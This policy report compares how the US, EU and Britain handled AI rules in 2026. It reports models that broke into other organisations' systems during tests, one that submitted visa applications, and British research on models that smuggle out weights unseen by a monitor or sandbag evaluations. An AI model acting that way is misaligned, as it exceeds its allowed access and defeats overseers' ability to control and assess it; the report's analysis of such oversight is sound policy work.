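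The 90 days would have mattered more if the review had been compulsory. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so a three-month freeze could have used up over two-fifths of the lead. That is a worst case, because a developer can keep testing and improving a model while the government examines it. Anthropic waited longer than 30 days with Mythos. It announced the model in April but didn't offer one of the same class for general use until June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

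A voluntary review can't force any delay, so Trump's objection makes sense only if he expected companies to feel obliged to take part. That was a reasonable expectation. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) advises developers that participation may become an industry norm, and Cooksey mentions a fear that the voluntary system will later become mandatory. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had managed voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

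Trump may have cancelled for other reasons, such as Sacks's advice or the industry's complaints, and cited China because it sounded better. Even so, he expected people to see the race with China as a respectable reason for rejecting a safeguard against cyberattacks.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered" a need for something it had dismantled in its first year. His criticism has some basis, because Trump had dropped Biden's reporting requirements for developers and seventeen months later replaced part of them with a voluntary arrangement.

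### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the following months, several companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic and notes similar disclosures from OpenAI and Meta. Some technology executives suggested slowing the development of frontier models. On 29 September, Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

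Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the accord's text, shows that the monitoring is meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".

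That last promise concerns loss of control, which the June order barely addressed. The Accord also adds biological and chemical weapons. But a company could complete all four layers without checking whether its model discriminates against job applicants or encourages teenagers to harm themselves.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which in practice means it creates no legal duty. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law over time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

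Some officials believe that the Accord has more force than it appears to. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's new AI task force, argues that audits and reports to a board have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells a board that the company's controls are failing and the company assures investors that all is well, the investors may be able to sue. The risk of such a lawsuit is a real incentive, especially for a publicly traded company, but it protects investors from false statements. A company that disclosed weak controls would have little to fear, and if its model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would need to sue under some other law.

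The Accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping its promises |

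None of the deadlines requires an auditor to finish its work. A company could hire one on December 31, receive the first report in 2028 and still have met every deadline. The standards are also internal, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates will make it easier to see which companies have ignored the Accord, but they won't help much in judging how good the controls are.

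### The task force and Trump's condition for guardrails

The leaders of the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, used tougher language after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. They told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, adding that slow notification and poor repairs "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes this instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

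The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be both civilian and military, and "model control and accountability". It is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. The government's demand for reports therefore sounds compulsory but is not backed by any new law. Officials could still pressure a company in other ways, for instance through its federal contracts.

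Curi describes a split inside the administration. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary in charge of building the reporting system, worry that new rules would slow model development or reduce competition. Kupor insisted that everyone agreed with the president on the main point, that "we need to win".

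In November Trump stated the same policy briefly, saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). A rule could meet the condition in the first remark, but the second leaves very little room for a binding rule, even one that imposes little burden.

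### What the federal measures cover and whom they bind

| Measure | Harms | Who acts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order: protection of federal systems | Cyber misuse | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies |
| June order: early access to models | Cyber misuse | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary |
| Accord | Cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Six companies | Voluntary |
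| Demand for incident reports | Loss of control, cyber misuse | AI companies | No new law behind it |
| Chip export controls | Military and AI gains by rivals | Chipmakers and exporters | Binding |

None of these measures addresses discrimination, harm to children, sexual deepfakes or false political content. They indirectly give privacy some protection, because a model that breaks into a hospital's database may expose patients' records.

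This list of harms fits the selectivity claim well, but the last column of the table does not. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects consumers and is binding, while the Accord is a set of promises about catastrophes. If the White House were accepting measures because they addressed security, the Accord should have been at least as strict as the Act. The two measures make more sense together if the administration mainly wants to avoid binding duties that could slow model developers. Compulsory safety tests would affect those developers much more than the Act does.

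The March 2026 framework is an exception, because in it the White House asked Congress to place binding duties on AI services that children use. But those duties apply to finished products, and a company could add parental controls to a chatbot without delaying the training of its next model.

### Measures aimed at China

People who make the race argument find it much easier to support measures that slow the rival than measures that slow American developers. The main example of a measure that slows the rival is export controls on advanced chips. These controls are binding, and companies that break them risk fines and prosecution. They also reduce the competition American developers face for the most advanced chips.

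Even so, the US government has also moved to loosen its limits on chip exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". That December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

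Supporters of such sales also use the race argument, saying that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them and buy less from Chinese chipmakers. Trump had used similar reasoning in a July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which was meant to reduce the world's dependence on adversaries' AI by selling American systems abroad. Opponents reply that the chips will help China train better models now, while any lasting dependence is speculative. The opponents' case is stronger for the contest over models, where computing power is scarce, but the supporters' case is stronger for the economic contest. Either way, officials loosened a security measure while claiming that doing so would help the country win.

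The campaign against distillation is simpler, because American developers gain from it directly. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Trump's June order made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it has no specific rule on distillation.

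Stopping distillation would still burden American companies. A developer has to watch for customers who send suspicious numbers of requests and may have to check who they are, which also means collecting more information about ordinary users.

### California and New York

Two state laws cover almost the same harms as the Accord and add legal penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days,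 or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to California's. A company that meets the stricter deadline will usually satisfy both states, so the complaint that companies would face fifty different state regimes is weaker here than for most AI laws.

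Order 14365 and the March framework both put these state laws at risk. If the White House wanted to spare security measures, it should have welcomed the laws or at least ignored them. The framework's supporters can reasonably say that protection against weapons is a federal job, because the federal government has intelligence agencies and can test models with classified information. That would be a good reason to replace the state laws with a federal one, but the White House has so far offered the Accord, which no court can enforce.

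Both state laws have nevertheless survived, while Colorado's legislature repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This contrast is only limited support for the weaker form of the selectivity claim, because the laws burden companies unequally. SB 53's main duties apply to a few very large developers and consist mostly of publishing and reporting. Colorado's act covered employers, lenders and landlords across the state, who had more reason to complain to legislators and whose votes those legislators needed.

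Opposition can weaken a security rule without preventing it, as happened in California. SB 1047 would have required safety tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. The two bills covered much the same harms, but SB 53 imposed lighter duties. Nobody can say how much of the change came from the race argument, since SB 1047's opponents also objected to its cost and its effect on open models.

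### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stricter federal rules than the White House has. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change for Lori Trahan, whose June draft with Jay Obernolte would have blocked some of those laws.

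| Proposal | Main difference from the others | When the government or courts could act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | When a model is judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Official approval before release | Before any advanced model comes out |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for developers | Before release and after an injury |
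| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators need no licence | When a court accepts that a catastrophe is imminent |

All four concern frontier models, so ordinary hiring software would probably fall outside them. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering consumer harms, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent accessed a clinic's database without being told to and published the records, patients might be able to sue its developer. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would have a harder case, because the employer had asked the model to choose among applicants.

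The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Few measures could conflict more directly with the race argument. Most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act's approval system is the kind of preclearance that Trump disclaimed in June. Democrats will control both houses from January, but any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

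Anthropic's bill covers the narrowest set of dangers. Politico published the confidential text in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the reaction. The government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had good reason to worry about the word "imminent", because a model that makes hacking cheaper may do its damage through thousands of separate attacks over several months, none of them a catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

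## What did the European Union postpone, keep and add when it turned to competitiveness?

In July 2026 the European Union (EU) postponed its main AI rules against discrimination by sixteen months, days before they were due to start. The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It left unchanged the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, may soon use against OpenAI and Anthropic. The European record seems to fit the selectivity claim better than the American one does, since Washington's security measures for model developers are mostly voluntary. But Europe's race argument is mainly economic, and the EU may have postponed the discrimination rules because the technical standards weren't ready.

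### Behind two rivals

Trump's race argument is about keeping a lead, while the European version starts from the fear that Europe has already fallen behind both the United States and China. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made this case in a September 2024 report on competitiveness requested by the Commission. He noted that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 came from the United States, and that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. He blamed the gap partly on overlapping digital rules, but also on weak investment and a market still split along national lines. His report called for up to €800 billion a year in extra investment.

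The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. Most of it is about building infrastructure, such as up to five "gigafactories", which are computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. On regulation, the Commission offered companies a help desk and promised to look for ways to simplify the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said at the launch that the global race for AI was "far from over".

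A country that is behind in AI has different reasons to cut rules than a country that leads. An American senator can argue that a safety test for frontier models would make the United States lose its lead. This argument doesn't work for Europe, because most frontier developers are American, and a rule that slows them down doesn't put Europe further behind. Europe's argument is therefore mainly a reason to loosen rules for the banks, employers and manufacturers that build or use AI there, and only a weak reason to loosen them for OpenAI. The main exception is the French company Mistral, which trains large models itself.

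By 2026 officials mostly talked about competitiveness rather than a race. The European Commission said the aim was "to boost Europe's competitiveness" (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*). The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, welcomed "a more competitive European Union" in a statement that the EU's diplomatic service republished (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). The reasons legislators gave in the law itself mention neither China nor the United States.

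### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different rules for AI depending on its purpose and how much harm it could do. Most of the rules relevant here fall into three groups.

- Prohibited uses. Since February 2025 the EU has banned a short list of practices, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which is how Clearview AI built its own.
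- High-risk uses. These include hiring, education, credit, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Developers must check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Businesses that use a system to help make decisions about people must tell them.
- General-purpose models. Since August 2025 developers have had to document their models. Those with the most capable models, by default any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". An official code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

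The Act separately requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Parliament approved a revised version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final dates.

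| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

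The delay will last much longer than sixteen months for some products. The Act exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can sell the same program to new employers in 2030 without ever meeting the Act's requirements on bias. This exemption existed before, but the later start date extends it to products released during the extra sixteen months. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

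The legislators also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that employees understand it well enough. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but they judge to be harmless. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the Council's position in March reflected some of their concerns about the package. Under the final law, companies must still register these systems but can supply less information.

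The omnibus could help people who face discrimination by making it easier to find bias in AI systems. A developer can't easily tell whether a hiring program rejects more disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled, but EU law tightly restricts the use of health data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use the data only if nothing else would work, must keep it from outsiders, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

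The European Parliament and Council justify the new permission by calling bias correction a "substantial public interest", whereas Trump's December 2025 order treated it as a possible source of false results. The permission doesn't require developers to check for bias, and the AI Act's existing duty to look for bias in hiring software won't start until December 2027. Ordinary equality law still applies to employers.

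### A ban that reaches developers

The Council and Parliament each added a version of the ban on sexual deepfakes in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's proposal had not included one. Agence Europe links the ban to the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request.

The ban applies to a developer whose system is meant to produce such images, as a "nudification" app is. It also applies to the developer of a general image generator if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical skill, and the developer has no adequate safeguards. Suitable safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and blocking finished images. Businesses and public bodies are also forbidden to use any AI system to make such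 images. The ban doesn't cover private use, such as a student making a fake nude of a classmate, though criminal law may. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons, and it permits images that the person depicted has explicitly agreed to. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception that lets safety testers check whether a model will produce it.

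The American TAKE IT DOWN Act puts no comparable duty on the company behind the model. The EU imposed a stricter consumer protection on AI developers than that Act does, in a law it passed to make business easier. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the aim was to extend "certain timelines" while "strengthening protections where possible". If competitiveness counts as a race argument, the stricter protection refutes the strong form of the selectivity claim in Europe.

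### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused its system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise.

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among legislators. Vice President Vance spoke against excessive regulation in Paris the same day, but the Commission spends months preparing the programme, so the timing is weak evidence of American influence. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to improve competitiveness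 and cut red tape, and was not responding to pressure from Washington. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, replied that dropping it would create legal uncertainty and benefit only the largest technology companies.

The Commission's defenders can point to the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. It gives claimants help with evidence similar to that in the withdrawn directive. It compensates people for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program therefore still gets most of what the withdrawn directive would have offered, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program does not.

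EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to find. The records that the AI Act will require from developers could supply some of them, though the omnibus has postponed that duty too.

### Personal data

A separate omnibus, which hasn't passed, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that some information that could identify a person would no longer count. It also wanted to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

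In October 2026 the member governments rejected the new definition but backed a version of the training changes. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council also accepted an exemption that would let companies process sensitive data while developing and running AI, though it added safeguards (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)).

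The privacy group noyb saw "massive loopholes for AI" in the Council's position (noyb, *AI*, 2026). Its founder, Max Schrems, had warned a month earlier that everything people have ever typed into a digital system would become "fair game for AI corporations to use" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). The European Trade Union Institute worries that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work (Turki, 2026, on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page). Turki adds that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

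Europe has not yet loosened its limits on training data, which are among the consumer protections most vulnerable to the race argument. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's factions were far apart in early October. Negotiations with the Council can't begin until Parliament settles its position.

### What went ahead

The duties on general-purpose models started on time in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating a model, restricting its sale in the EU, and fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

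Its first targets may be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models reached the internet during tests last summer and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

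Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that arise from "development", and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, Europe's binding rule on loss of control won't cover the stage at which these models escaped. Otherwise, the Commission will have a power over unreleased models that no American agency has.

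The omnibus also strengthened central enforcement. It put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles AI, in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest platforms. Its officials may enter a company's European premises and copy its records. Grok appears to fall into both categories, so the AI Office would probably enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes against it. A national authority would usually oversee a small firm's hiring program, but several governments were late in setting up their authorities.

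### Did the kind of harm decide the delay?

The legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, which were delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The Act uses broad terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, and the standards are supposed to explain how to measure it. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and the Commission was late with its own guidance on which uses count as high-risk. If the duties had applied on schedule, a small company would have had to pay lawyers to interpret the law without the standards or the guidance.

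Critics thought this did not justify weakening protection. In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups and unions called the Commission's plans "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technology expert Robin Berjon disputes the economic reasoning. Berjon agrees with Draghi that European rules have become too complicated, but argues that businesses invest where they can trust the rules and predict how officials will enforce them. Postponing duties just before they start makes them less predictable and penalises companies that prepared on time.

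The scope of the delay supports the explanation that the EU postponed the rules because the standards weren't ready. It postponed the rules for every high-risk use listed in the Act, including AI used in the safety of power and water systems, along with the requirement that high-risk AI resist cyberattacks. If the EU had wanted to delay only consumer protections, it would have kept the original date for infrastructure. The bans could go ahead because they didn't depend on the missing standards.

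Late standards explain only part of the delay, though. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, but the omnibus postponed this duty along with the rest. Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. The legislators fixed the start at December 2027, so the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are ready sooner. A fixed date gives companies more certainty, which was McNamara's stated aim, but it may also give them more time than they need.

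The guidance for the general-purpose rules was also late, but the Commission did not propose to delay those rules. The code of practice was due in May 2025 and came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. That same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. A Commission spokesperson said there would be "no pause", but four months later the Commission proposed to delay only the high-risk rules. Draghi had said in September that the early stages of the Act had gone smoothly but that the high-risk stage should wait.

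The two cases aren't identical, because the companies at least had a finished code before the general-purpose duties began. The strictest general-purpose rules also apply to only a handful of developers, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would cost thousands of European businesses money. An economic race argument therefore gives the EU good reason to relieve those businesses first, and that reason would apply even if their software had nothing to do with discrimination.

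The missing standards therefore best explain the delay itself, and the cost to European business probably explains why it was so long and complete. The kind of harm seems to have mattered more in the withdrawal of the liability directive, although the Commission also had a plausible reason to think that proposal was stuck.

### The fate of each harm

| Harm | European rule | Fate by early December 2026 |
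|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duties for AI in hiring, credit and policing | Postponed |
| Discrimination | Easier lawsuits under the AI Liability Directive | Dropped before becoming law |
| Discrimination | Wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | Newly added, but optional |
| Privacy | Ban on untargeted scraping of faces | Kept as binding |
| Privacy | GDPR limits on AI training | Kept as binding, with changes proposed |
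| Harm to children | Ban on systems that make child abuse material | Newly added |
| Sexual deepfakes | Ban on systems that make them | Newly added |
| Fraud | General fraud law and the Act's ban on harmful manipulation | Kept as binding |
| False or political content | Marks on AI-generated content | Kept as binding, after a four-month delay for older systems |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Systemic risk duties for the most capable models | Kept as binding |
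| Loss of control | Systemic risk duties for the most capable models | Kept as binding |

The rules on discrimination fared worst, as the weaker form of the selectivity claim predicts. This result depends partly on how the high-risk rules are classified, because the same postponement also covered rules on infrastructure security. Counting those as a security measure would make the table less one-sided, but the duties on weapons and cyberattacks would still have fared better than those on hiring.

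The EU has also weakened its discrimination rules less than Colorado did, because the European duties remain law with a fixed starting date. If the standards are ready by December 2027, legislators will no longer be able to cite missing standards as a reason to postpone the hiring rules again.

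## What happened to AI rules in Britain, Canada and Australia?

Britain, Canada and Australia have not passed a general AI law, but Britain and Australia have added binding rules on sexual deepfakes and children's safety online. None of the three expects to build the most capable models first. Their governments want investment, access to American models and good relations with Washington, so ministers seldom argue that a rule would let China win. They more often say that it would slow growth or drive companies away. This reasoning has also held back security measures, including a law for developers of the most powerful models that Britain promised but never introduced.

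### Britain renames its safety institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for the institute's tests: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute was not a regulator and had no power over model releases.

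On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

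Kyle said the changes would help Britain "to unleash AI and grow the economy", and the announcement doesn't mention any rival country. He may also have had Washington in mind. Vice President Vance had criticised heavy regulation at the Paris summit three days earlier, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) said Kyle's remarks struck "a very similar note" to recent calls to avoid being risk-averse. But Britain didn't copy its institute's new name from the United States, because the Trump administration didn't rename its own institute until June.

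Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who feared a shift from safety to national security. Readers can compare the 2023 plan with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) described in May 2025.

| Harm | 2023 plan | 2025 agenda |
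|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | Not among the six risk areas |
| Privacy | Privacy harms | Not among the six risk areas |
| Harm to children | Nothing specific | Ways to combat child abuse images, as an emerging topic |
| Fraud | Cybercrime in general | Criminal misuse, including scams that impersonate people |
| False or political content | Disinformation and effects on democracy | Manipulation, and the mass spread of AI-generated content |
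| Weapons and cyber misuse | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |

Work on loss of control continued. Ten days after the renaming, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's researchers then built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The researchers also planned tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly so that its testers underestimate it. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

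Kyle's assurance was therefore accurate about loss of control but not about discrimination and privacy. How much work the change ended is unclear, because the 2023 paper described only what the tests would "likely" cover, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, says its focus "from the start has been on security". Companies' legal duties also stayed the same, so an employer that uses a biased program still has to obey the Equality Act. But the institute has more than 100 technical staff and early access to unreleased models, so it was unusually well placed to check them for bias.

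Kyle's list also counts two consumer harms, fraud and child sexual abuse, as security issues. The list shows that the institute took on more work to protect pensioners and children but dropped its plans to protect job applicants. Sorting the harms by the government's labels would miss this difference, because all the research that Britain kept is labelled as security. Securitisation might explain why the label helped some victims, but it doesn't explain why ministers applied it so unevenly.

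### The British AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The UK government repeated the promise in a response on AI and cyber security, describing "highly targeted legislation" that would build on companies' voluntary commitments. That legislation still had not appeared by May 2026, when the King's Speech set out the government's plans for the next session of Parliament (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). One of the 37 bills announced in the speech would create "sandboxes" in which businesses could test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

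Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer. He broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Verdict, *The fall of DSIT*). His government struggled to agree on how far new rules should go or which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a committee of MPs that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

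By October Narayan sounded more willing to act. In his statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) named deepfake fraud and "nudification" tools alongside cyberattacks, and said Britain couldn't rely solely on developers to assess their own models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes his promise to "legislate wherever necessary". The government planned to work through a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It would consider using the bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, and would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses.

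A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would come in later regulations, after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, Britain could gain a significant binding security power without passing an AI bill, though its strength will depend on the regulations.

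The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to halt dangerous releases. Without a right of access, the institute can test models only if their developers cooperate. Parliament's human rights committee had asked in September for a general AI law with duties in proportion to risk, which would presumably have covered hiring and credit as well. The government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators.

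On 30 November Burnham told MPs that international principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner. He admitted that the cyber bill doesn't fully deal with AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there is no timetable for a separate bill and that equality, privacy and consumer law still applies.

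### The fear of losing access

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more openly competitive reason on 6 December. He told the BBC that the problem would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that Reynolds also said much of the race was between the United States and China, and opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such tests to become the norm.

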